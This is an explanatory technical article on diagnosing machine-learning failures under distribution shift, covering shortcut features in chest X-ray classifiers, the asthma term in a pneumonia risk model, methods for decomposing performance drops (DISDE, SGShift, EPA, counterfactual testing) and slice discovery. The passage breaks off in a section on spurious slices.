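# Using interpretability to diagnose model errors and adapt models to new environments

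## Why a model that tested well can fail in a new setting

Interpretability is the study of how machine learning models arrive at their outputs. When a model that did well in testing starts to make mistakes in a new setting, an engineer can use interpretability to find out what in the model or its input is responsible, then repair the model or adapt it to the new conditions.

The data a model learns from is the *source*, the data it is used on is the *target*, and any difference between them is a *distribution shift*. Developers usually test a model by setting aside some source data before training and scoring the model on it afterwards. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it measures performance only on the source, because the held-out examples share the source's peculiarities.

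A model that depends on peculiarities of its data source can fail in a new setting. A *spurious feature* is a property that correlates with the correct answer in the training data but does not determine it, and a *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on such a feature. Some researchers call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that uses them can score well throughout model selection and evaluation. They give the example of an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, which would do well on any test set with the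 same tags.

### The pneumonia classifiers

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital, and a network in Indiana. They trained an image-recognition model on pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

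The two training hospitals had very different pneumonia rates. At Mount Sinai, where most images were portable scans of inpatients, 34.2% of X-rays were labeled with pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking the images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at them, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. A second network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the frame, but the tokens were not essential. On average, 35.7 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify its hospital with at least 95% certainty.

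A network can identify the hospital, but that doesn't prove the pneumonia classifier did so. To test this, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training data (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on held-out images, same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
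|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model tested, and none of the improvement carried over to Indiana. (Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise. The gap between the columns is much better established than the decline within the last one.)

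Scored on each training hospital separately, the pooled model had an AUC of only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was higher than either. The combined score of 0.931 was too high because it also gave the model credit for telling the hospitals apart, and breaking the results down by hospital would have exposed this without any new data. Building a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, for example, a network perfectly separated emergency department scans from ward scans. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates, and the researchers noticed the visible differences only when they went through images by hand.

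Removing the obvious markers from an X-ray does not remove every clue to its source. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) removed everything except the heart and lung tissue, and a standard network could still identify which of four public collections an image came from, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 98.96 out of 100. Models can also use one condition as a shortcut for detecting another. Tests with *RoentMod*, a tool that adds synthetic findings to real X-rays, showed this in models built to report many conditions.

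The size of the resulting drop varies a good deal. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public datasets and found substantial losses when they tested on the others. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, got a more mixed result. Their convolutional network, trained on NIH data, ranked patients almost as well at Stanford (average AUC 0.824, against 0.857 at NIH on the same findings) and better in Hanoi, where the labels were cleaner. But the threshold, the score above which the model reports a finding, failed. At Stanford the share of edema cases that the network flagged fell from 0.424 to 0.008, a drop that the AUC does not show because the network still ranked edema cases well.

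### Covariate shift and concept shift

Write *X* for the input and *Y* for the correct answer. The data as a whole follow a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)$$

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, *P(X)*, changes while the relation of inputs to answers, *P(Y|X)*, stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a sentiment classifier moved from one social media platform to another. The posts will differ, but any given post probably expresses the same sentiment on both. Under *concept shift*, the relation itself changes. The paper's example is a classifier that sorts articles into local and world news. If it is moved to a newspaper in another country, the same article may need the opposite label.

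The right fix depends on the type of shift. Under covariate shift, the answers in the source data are still correct, but the data may have too few examples of the inputs that have become common. Under concept shift, some of those answers are now wrong, and more training on them won't help. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) associates covariate shift mainly with images, since people label the same picture consistently, and concept shift with tables, where important variables are often missing.

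The textbook definition of concept shift is hard to apply to real cases, because it compares the answers for the same input in two settings, and two hospitals never hold the same X-ray. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes pairing source inputs with target inputs by optimal transport (roughly, matching the two collections so that the total distance between paired items is as small as possible) and comparing the answers within each pair. The pneumonia data also mix several changes. A radiologist would read most images the same way in Indiana as in New York, which suggests covariate shift, along with a change in how common the disease is. But Mount Sinai's labelling counted pneumonia more liberally than the other sites' did, which is a small concept shift. A shortcut can also make a fairly harmless shift behave like a harmful one, because a model that relies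 on the hospital marker depends on the chance of pneumonia *given the marker*, and that chance changes completely from one hospital to the next.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Hospital data rarely come with a list of their spurious features, so researchers often test remedies on datasets with a deliberately planted shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the most common one, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the background alone usually gives the right answer.

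Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background divide the images into four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%.

Average accuracy can be high while accuracy on one group is low because each group counts in proportion to its share of the training data, as it would in an ordinary held-out test. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that data, so a model could get all of them wrong and still average 98.8%. The training error doesn't reveal the problem either, since the network classified the training images almost perfectly in all four groups. It had fitted the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

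Worst-group accuracy can be measured only if someone already knows what the groups are. Sagawa and colleagues made their images themselves, so they could also balance the backgrounds in their validation and test sets. They warn that tuning a model on a skewed validation set would be harder and noisier. A good score also applies only to the current makeup of each group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species inside the minority group without changing the backgrounds. Most existing remedies then lost a notable part of their worst-group accuracy, and one that had been slightly ahead on the original data dropped by about 34.7%.

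### What a "part of a model" can be

Researchers trace model errors to several kinds of causes. The most familiar is an *input feature*, such as a region of an image, a word, or a column in a table. An *attribution* is a score for how much a feature contributed to an output. A *concept* is a property that a human can name, such as "water background", and that a model may represent internally. This sense of the word is unrelated to concept shift. Concepts seldom correspond to fixed pixels. Some networks, known as concept bottleneck models, score named concepts first and predict only from those scores, but in most networks researchers have to search for the concepts.

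A *component* is any part of the network that an engineer can alter separately, such as a neuron, a convolution filter, an attention head or a whole layer. For a given input, each layer produces a vector of numbers, its *activation*, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. A *direction* in that space often tracks a concept better than any single neuron does. If *h* is the activation and *v* is a direction of length one, the dot product *h·v* measures how far the activation lies along that direction.

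*Ablation* means switching off a component or a direction to see how the output changes. To ablate a component, the experimenter sets its value to zero or to its average. To ablate a direction, given by a unit vector *v*, the experimenter subtracts the part of the activation *h* that lies along it, leaving *h* − (*h·v*)*v*. If a bird classifier stops making mistakes on unusual backgrounds after this subtraction, that is evidence that the direction was causing them.

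A *probe* is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, trained to read a property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that every tissue-image model it evaluated strongly represents the medical centre a sample came from, but had to examine separately whether this leads to wrong diagnoses.

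A probe requires someone to name the property in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here *b* is a constant, each *d<sub>i</sub>* is a direction in the dictionary, and nearly all the weights *a<sub>i</sub>* are zero for any one input. The features are unlabeled, so a person or another model must work out what each one responds to.

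### The asthma term

There is one type of model for which none of this machinery is necessary. In a generalised additive model the prediction is a sum of one curve per feature. For a probability of death *p* it has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

The left side is the log-odds, β<sub>0</sub> is a baseline, and each *f* is a curve we can plot and inspect. A curve raises the predicted risk where it is above zero and lowers the risk where it is below zero.

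Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, adding a few terms for pairs of features. The aim was to decide which patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843), so making it legible did not reduce its accuracy. But the plot for asthma showed a negative score, which meant that having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of dying of pneumonia.

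Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma really did die less often than other patients in the data, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. In an invented example, the baseline log-odds of death is −2.197, which corresponds to a 10% risk. If asthma contributes −0.3, the predicted risk falls to 7.6%. If the true contribution without intensive care were +0.5, the risk would be 15.5%, about double the prediction.

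A hospital that used this model for admissions might therefore send home asthma patients, who had done well because they were admitted. This is a concept shift: the data doesn't record the level of care, and the risk that goes with asthma changes when care changes. An ordinary test set cannot reveal the fault, because its asthma patients also received intensive care, so the negative term is correct for them. Removing the term may even lower the test score a little. Whether the term is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to predict what happens under existing care, but says it needs repair before it guides treatment.

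An expert can easily repair the model by setting the asthma curve to zero, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues centre every curve to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes the alternative of adding a feature for the patient's earlier care and retraining the model, which would probably turn the asthma term positive. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an editing tool, GAM Changer, and reports using it with a physician to delete the asthma effect from the same pneumonia model. The paper calls this edit conservative, because it places patients with asthma at average risk when they arguably belong above it, and says that further experiments should determine whether more adjustment is needed.

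The asthma problem had been known since the 1990s, when a separate rule-based system revealed it. The researchers assumed that their neural network, the most accurate model they had, shared the problem. They could have patched the network for asthma, but they decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't find out what else was wrong with it. The additive model later showed that there were other such problems in the data. It predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Caruana and colleagues also warn that the model's curves describe correlations, and that adding or removing a feature and retraining may change the shape of the other curves.

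### When a diagnosis is good enough to act on

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible, using two criteria. *Concreteness* is how precisely the work specifies an action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" rates low, while an exact specification rates high. *Validation* is how well researchers have tested whether the action brings a benefit outside interpretability. For changes to a model, the paper calls for comparisons with ordinary alternatives such as prompting or fine-tuning, as well as other interpretability methods. It also calls for evidence that altering the identified part has the predicted effect, that unrelated abilities survive, and that the result holds across different models and settings. The paper does not require this of all research and leaves room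 for exploratory work, but these are sensible requirements for a diagnosis that someone intends to act on.

By this standard, the asthma diagnosis is very concrete, since it identifies one curve and the value to replace it with. But it is less well validated, because it rests on medical knowledge and a plausible account of how the pattern arose rather than on outcomes among asthma patients who received ordinary care. In the X-ray study, by contrast, the experiment with altered pneumonia rates is a strong test of the diagnosis, but Zech and colleagues recommend testing at a variety of hospitals before deployment, which would expose the fault without repairing the network.

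## Measuring the drop and finding the inputs that fail

When a deployed model loses accuracy, an engineer should find out what changed in the data before examining the model's internals. The mix of inputs may have changed (covariate shift), or the relation between inputs and answers may have changed (concept shift). The software that turns raw records into the model's inputs (the data pipeline) may also have broken. Retraining can help after a real change in the population, but a broken pipeline needs repair, because retraining on its output would only fit the model to the fault. Measured accuracy can also fall while the predictions are as good as before, if the people who label the new data mark a disease as present more readily, as Mount Sinai's did in the pneumonia study.

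*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) applies such checks in sequence to credit-scoring models. The analyst tests whether a different mix of borrowers explains the drop, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the remainder to the model itself, which corresponds to concept shift. That remainder also includes anything the earlier checks missed, so measuring concept shift directly is better where the data allow it.

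### Splitting the drop into three terms

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes DISDE, a method that measures how much of a performance drop comes from each kind of shift. It needs only enough labels from the target to evaluate the model there, which may be far fewer than are needed to train a new one.

Let *P* be the source distribution and *Q* the target. Let ℓ be the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model's average loss on inputs with the value *x* is

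$$R_P(x) = E_P[\ell(f(X),Y)\mid X=x]$$

in the source, and *R<sub>Q</sub>(x)* is the same quantity in the target. The drop to explain is *E<sub>Q</sub>[R<sub>Q</sub>(X)]* − *E<sub>P</sub>[R<sub>P</sub>(X)]*. Both the inputs and the loss on each input differ between these two averages, so the natural approach is to change one at a time. The difficulty is that *R<sub>P</sub>(x)* has no value for an input that never occurs in the source. Cai and colleagues therefore introduce a *shared distribution S*, which covers only inputs that occur in both settings and gives most weight to those that are common in both:

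$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Adding and subtracting the average losses under *S* splits the drop into three terms:

$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{more of the hard familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or unseen inputs}}$$

*S* can't be sampled directly, but it can be approximated by weighting source and target examples using a classifier trained to tell them apart. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both, and π(*x*) is its probability that *x* came from the target, each source example gets the weight π(*x*) and each target example gets 1 − π(*x*). An example that obviously belongs to one setting therefore gets little weight.

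Suppose a hospital that treats nobody over 70 trains a model to predict readmissions, and a second hospital with many older patients adopts it.

| | Under 40 | 40 to 70 | Over 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source patients | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Share of target patients | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Share in the shared distribution | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Error rate in the source | 4% | 20% | unknown |
| Error rate in the target | 8% | 28% | 40% |

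The third row comes from the formula for *s*: 0.75 × 0.25 / 1 = 0.1875 for the youngest group and 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.125 for the middle one, which scale to 60% and 40%. The average error is 8% on source patients, 10.4% on the shared patients with source error rates, 16% on the shared patients with target error rates, and 29% on all target patients. Of the 21-point drop, 2.4 points come from a shift toward harder but familiar patients, 5.6 from a changed relation, and 13 from patients of a kind absent from the source data.

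Each term suggests a remedy. To recover the 2.4 points, the hospital could give its existing middle-aged patients more weight in training. Recovering the 5.6 points requires new labels from the second hospital, or a variable that explains why similar patients now have different outcomes. To recover the 13 points, someone has to collect labelled records of patients over 70.

The last term needs some care because the relation between inputs and answers may also differ for patients over 70, and the source has no such patients for comparison. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that how a given input is allocated between the two covariate-shift terms can be somewhat arbitrary, but they found that their conclusions did not depend much on the exact formula for *S*.

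They tested the method on American census data, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They trained the model in West Virginia without education as an input, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. People in Maryland have more education on average, so people with identical inputs have different chances of employment in the two states. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the drop in accuracy to this change in the relation between the inputs and employment. Adding education to the inputs and retraining on West Virginia alone raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

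In another experiment, the researchers trained only on people aged 25 or under. Most of the drop was in the term for rare or unseen inputs, and training on more samples from all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data instead overrepresented young people, the term for familiar inputs was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers created these shifts, so they knew which remedy ought to work. An engineer who finds a large concept-shift term in Maryland would still have to guess that education was the missing variable.

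The decomposition also works on a network's internal features instead of raw inputs. Cai and colleagues used this to study DANN, a training method that pushes a network towards features with the same distribution in source and target. On satellite photographs of land use, DANN did no better on the target than ordinary training. The performance loss from shifted features fell, as intended, but the loss from a changed relation between features and labels grew.

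### Dividing the drop among causes

DISDE separates shifts in the inputs from shifts in the relation, but an engineer often wants to know which variable is responsible. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the drop among the steps that generate the data. The user supplies a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable,

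$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i)$$

and each factor is a mechanism that can change on its own. For any set of mechanisms, the method estimates how much the loss would rise if only those switched to their target versions. It does this by reweighting source examples.

The effect of changing one mechanism usually depends on which others have already changed. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages each mechanism's effect over every order in which the mechanisms could change. In an invented example, a new age mix alone raises the error by 3 points, a new relation between age and death alone raises it by 5, and both together raise it by 12. The age mix adds 3 points if it changes first and 7 if it changes second, so its share is 5. The relation adds 5 or 9, so its share is 7, and the two shares sum to the full 12.

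Zhang and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to 250 patients in the South. They removed some of the older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known shift. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) to age. Collecting data on more older Midwestern patients and retraining improved performance in the South by 10.8%, more than retraining on the few Southern patients, alone or merged with the original data. This remedy partly restored patients the researchers had removed, so the result is better evidence that the attribution was correct than of how much an engineer would gain in practice.

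On tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the accuracy loss to covariate shift. This result assumes that the image determines the label, which is reasonable when pathologists assign labels by looking at the image.

The method's main weakness is that it needs a causal graph. Suppose two variables rise together between source and target, and a model predicts *Y* from *X*. If *X* causes *Y*, the change in *X* is responsible for the lost accuracy, and if *Y* causes *X*, the change in *Y* is. The loss can be the same in both cases, and observational data generally cannot show which variable causes the other. The method also assumes that the user has measured every variable in the graph and that the target contains nothing outside the range of the source. The patients over 70 in the invented example would violate the last assumption.

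### Naming the features behind a shift

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, do without a causal graph. Their method, SGShift, is for concept shift in tabular data. It keeps the source model fixed and learns a correction from labelled target examples:

$$g\big(E_T[Y\mid X]\big) = h_S(X) + \phi(X)^\top\delta$$

Here *E<sub>T</sub>* is an average over the target, *h<sub>S</sub>(X)* is the source model's output, and *g* puts the prediction on the same scale (log-odds, for a yes-or-no outcome). By default φ(*X*) is the list of features, and δ holds one coefficient for each. Fitting minimises the loss on the target plus a penalty, λ‖δ‖<sub>1</sub>, that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. The features with nonzero coefficients are those whose relation to the answer seems to have changed. A person can read and question each coefficient,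 as with the asthma curve in the pneumonia model.

The method can still select features that merely correlate with the ones responsible for the drop. A version called SGShift-K therefore adds a "knockoff" for every feature, a synthetic column with the same correlations to the other features but no further connection to the answer. SGShift-K selects a feature only if it outperforms its knockoff.

To test the method on data where the shifted features were known, Lyu and colleagues took three medical datasets, simulated the labels, and altered the effect of randomly chosen features. They measured the AUC for ranking altered features above unaltered ones. With only a few altered features, SGShift-K averaged between 0.86 and 0.99 across datasets and model settings, while three alternatives ranged from 0.64 to 0.83. In the COVID-19 data, when more than 60% of the features shifted and the test model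 was of the same type as the one that generated the labels, basic SGShift scored 0.80, below the 0.86 of a simpler method that compares Shapley attributions between a source model and a target model. Adding the decoys, as SGShift-K does, raised the score to 0.95.

The method's main drawback is that it needs labelled target examples, though relatively few. On records of seriously ill hospital patients, SGShift-K found more than half of the altered features with 100 such examples and more than 85% with 500, at a false positive rate of 5%.

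On the original data, with its natural shifts, SGShift recovered 90% of the lost performance by correcting fewer than a third of the features, and in some cases only one. Reweighting for covariate shift recovered 15% at most. In 87 cases, an income model trained in one American state did worse in another, and SGShift recovered the loss in all of them by correcting fewer than half of the features. Correcting a minority of the features is therefore often enough for prediction, but this does not prove that only a few relations changed in the world.

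The features SGShift-K picked are medically plausible. After the Omicron variant arrived, for example, respiratory failure became a weaker predictor of COVID-19 hospitalisation, which fits reports that Omicron infects the lungs less readily. In another case, the AUC of a model that detects lupus from gene activity fell from 1.0 on Europeans to 0.84 on Asians. The method selected six genes out of 1,000, and published work links them to differences between ancestries. But so much has been published about genes that it is easy to find a plausible explanation for many of them, so the simulations are better evidence than these case studies.

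### Working without target labels

A bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, present a method (EPA) for tabular data that uses only unlabelled inputs from the target. It reweights the labelled source examples until chosen statistics match those of the target, while keeping the weights as even as possible. The solution gives example *i* the weight

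$$\lambda_i = \frac{\exp(\xi\cdot\Phi(X_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\xi\cdot\Phi(X_j))}$$

where Φ lists the statistics to match and ξ contains one adjustable number for each. The choice of statistics matters. A source with values of −1 and 1 has the same mean as a target with values of −2 and 2, so matching means would change nothing. EPA instead divides each feature, and the model's own prediction, into ten bins and matches the share of examples in every bin.

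The model's error on the reweighted source is the estimate of its error on the target. To identify the features behind a shift, EPA reweights the source to match the target on different subsets of features and measures how close each reweighting brings the whole source distribution to the target. It then selects the smallest subset that does nearly as well as the best one.

Amoukou and colleagues created 292 covariate shifts by splitting three public tables on one feature at a time. EPA detected 76.5% of the shifts that harmed the model, with false alarms on 5.6% of the others. Another method, SEES-D, detected slightly more, 79.1%, but raised false alarms on 17.8%. EPA was also better in most tests at identifying the feature used for the split, with up to 60% higher accuracy when the labels shifted too. EPA took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 448 for SEES-C, a more accurate version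 of SEES-D.

No reweighting method, including EPA, can reliably estimate the target error when source and target are so different that no single model could do well on both, and we cannot tell from unlabelled inputs whether this is the case. For example, people in Maryland had different chances of employment from people in West Virginia with the same recorded features, and reweighting West Virginia's labels by those features would not have revealed the difference.

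### Telling a new population from a broken pipeline

Unlabelled inputs are also ambiguous because a real change in behaviour and a data error can look the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, subscribers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will probably leave. Or a failed join (a step that matches rows from two database tables) may have replaced some activity counts with zeros, while the subscribers are as active as ever.

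Two standard estimators need no current labels. Importance weighting reweights older, labelled examples to match the current inputs, which assumes the population changed. Optimal transport pairs current inputs with labelled examples and uses their labels, which assumes the recorded values changed but the outcomes did not. The table compares their average errors in estimating the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

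| What had changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records, through a failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Using the wrong estimator was worse than assuming that nothing had happened, and so was using either one when both changes occurred together.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both the data fault and the population shift on the older data. Many pipelines log whether a join succeeded or when a table was last refreshed. An engineer can use these logs to recreate the fault, for instance by deleting the same fields at the same rate. The engineer then reweights the damaged data to match the current population, using only features that the fault did not affect, and scores the model against the old labels. A second run with one fault repaired estimates how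 much that repair would improve the score.

The researchers added simulated faults to twelve public prediction tasks and three datasets that run over time. When values were missing, the method's average error on the public tasks was 2.6 F1 points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting, 4.8 for assuming no change and 12.2 for optimal transport. On loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller F1 error (2.9 points against 3.4).

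In a simulation of twelve weeks at the streaming service, with labels arriving 37 days late, the size of a fault was a poor guide to how much harm it did. In week 6, the join to the user profiles failed for many subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little. A less conspicuous error in the payment categories did the most harm. In week 12, refreshing an outdated table would have lowered the F1 score. The method also missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled from the week before. The main experiments assume that the engineer correctly identified every fault. Estimates got worse as more faults went unidentified, and nobody has yet tested the method on real incidents.

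The choice among all these methods depends mostly on whether target labels exist, but each has a further requirement.

| Method | Target labels | Data tested | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISDE | Enough to evaluate the model | Tables, images | Inputs that overlap between source and target |
| Shapley attribution | Enough to evaluate the model | Tables, images | A correct causal graph |
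| SGShift | A hundred or more | Tables | A shift that a simple correction can describe |
| EPA | None | Tables | A model that could do well on both source and target |
| Counterfactual testing | None | Tables | Logs that reveal the pipeline faults |

### Finding slices

An engineer who knows that unfamiliar inputs account for most of a drop still needs to find those inputs. A *slice* is a set of inputs that share a describable property and on which the model errs unusually often, such as waterbirds on land. In tabular data, an engineer can search for slices by trying combinations of columns. Images have no columns, so slice-finding methods for images first have to supply descriptive features.

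*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes Barlow, a method that takes features from a second network. This network is trained to keep its answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the image, because people find the features of such networks easier to recognise. For each class of image, Barlow selects the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the model under inspection is right or wrong, then fits a decision tree with at most three levels to predict the errors. Each path through the tree is a candidate slice, such as "purses in which feature 1456 is weak". To work out what a feature means, a person looks at the images that activate it most, heatmaps of where it responds, and versions of the images altered to strengthen it.

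Singla and colleagues applied Barlow to a standard classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier misclassified 30.9% of all purses and 41.8% of those without a visible buckle. Errors on purses without a visible buckle made up 64% of all its errors on purses. Its predictions of "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, were wrong 20.9% of the time overall and 31.8% of the time when the dog had no collar. The two findings call for different remedies, because a collar is a spurious feature that has nothing to do with the breed, while a buckle is a legitimate sign of a purse on which the model relies too heavily.

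In a study with 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft, all could describe the features behind at least one of the two sets of errors they examined, and ten could describe both. They most often suggested collecting more data as a remedy. But Barlow's features belong to the second network, so they describe the images and may not match anything the failing model represents.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, use CLIP, a model that maps images and sentences to vectors in the same space. For each class, they take held-out images and fit a flat boundary that best separates those the classifier got right from those it got wrong. The direction *w* perpendicular to the boundary runs from hard images to easy ones. To describe it in words, they compare candidate captions with a generic one. If *r* is the vector for "a photo of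 a cat" and *c* is the vector for "a photo of a white cat on grass", the score of the longer caption is essentially

$$w\cdot\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}$$

and the most negative scores belong to the captions that best describe the hard images.

They first tested this on problems they had planted. In a set of face photographs where age correlated with gender, old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those that the boundary flagged as likely errors. In another test, they removed most examples of one subclass from each of twenty broader classes, such as beavers from aquatic mammals. The caption for the depleted subclass ranked as the hardest in 80% of cases and among the two hardest in 95%. With five candidate captions per class, random ranking would give 20% and 40%.

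On chest X-rays without fluid around the lungs, the method picked out images taken from front to back. The clearer back-to-front view requires a patient who is well enough to stand, so the view is a clue to how ill someone is, much like the portable scans at Mount Sinai. Front-to-back images made up 38% of this class and 60% of the flagged images. They also made up 55% of the classifier's actual errors, so a simple count would have exposed the same pattern if someone had thought to check the view. The value of the method lies in suggesting what to check. It finds only one direction per class, however, and so may miss a second problem. (SpRAy, an alternative, clusters heatmaps of individual predictions.)

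### Slices from concepts and from language models

A caption from CLIP describes the images on which a model fails, but CLIP was not involved in that model's decisions. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that such descriptions can be inaccurate and carry over the outside model's biases. Their method is for concept bottleneck models, which make predictions from named concepts. It switches each concept off and on to measure how much the prediction changes, and keeps the concepts that most influence predictions on the misclassified images. It then groups these images by their concept scores and describes each group by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

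Konforti and colleagues report that this recovers known biases better than earlier methods on several benchmarks. The explanations have a clear advantage over captions because they use quantities that enter the prediction. But most deployed models have no concept bottleneck, and an explanation cannot include a concept that is missing from the list.

A single mistake by a language model can suggest a slice. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 wrongly answering that Montreal is further north than London. GPT-5 also wrongly answered that a traveller from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both errors would follow from a rule that colder places are further north. Confirming such a pattern normally takes many human judgments, so the researchers studied how to ask for fewer. They train a small classifier to recognise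 members of a slice, ask a person about the examples on which it is least certain, and repeat.

They tested this on online comments labelled for toxicity, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model. For comments in a slice called "disagree", a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labelled examples out of 12,504. Features from a sparse autoencoder helped a simpler linear classifier, which reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels, whereas on the raw activations it reached 81.0% with 3,500. The neural network did not benefit from these features, scoring 82.2% with them. Slices about identity, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, probably because the comments in them share vocabulary. People had already defined all of these slices, so the experiment tests only how many labels it takes to recognise an existing category. Accuracy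 also overstates performance on rare slices, because a classifier that always predicts "no" scores well on them.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) instead generates new test questions, uses a tree search to decide where to look for more failures, and groups the failures into recurring types. It found a much broader range of failures than fixed benchmarks did. The paper recommends human review of the results, which is sensible because a wrong reference answer can make a model's correct answer look wrong.

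### Slices that are noise and descriptions that fit by chance

A search through many candidate slices will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of all inputs, and an engineer examines 1,000 random groups of 50 inputs each. Even if the errors follow no pattern, about 25 of the groups will have an error rate of 20% or more. If the engineer tested those 25 again on fresh inputs, fewer than one on average would still have an error rate that high.

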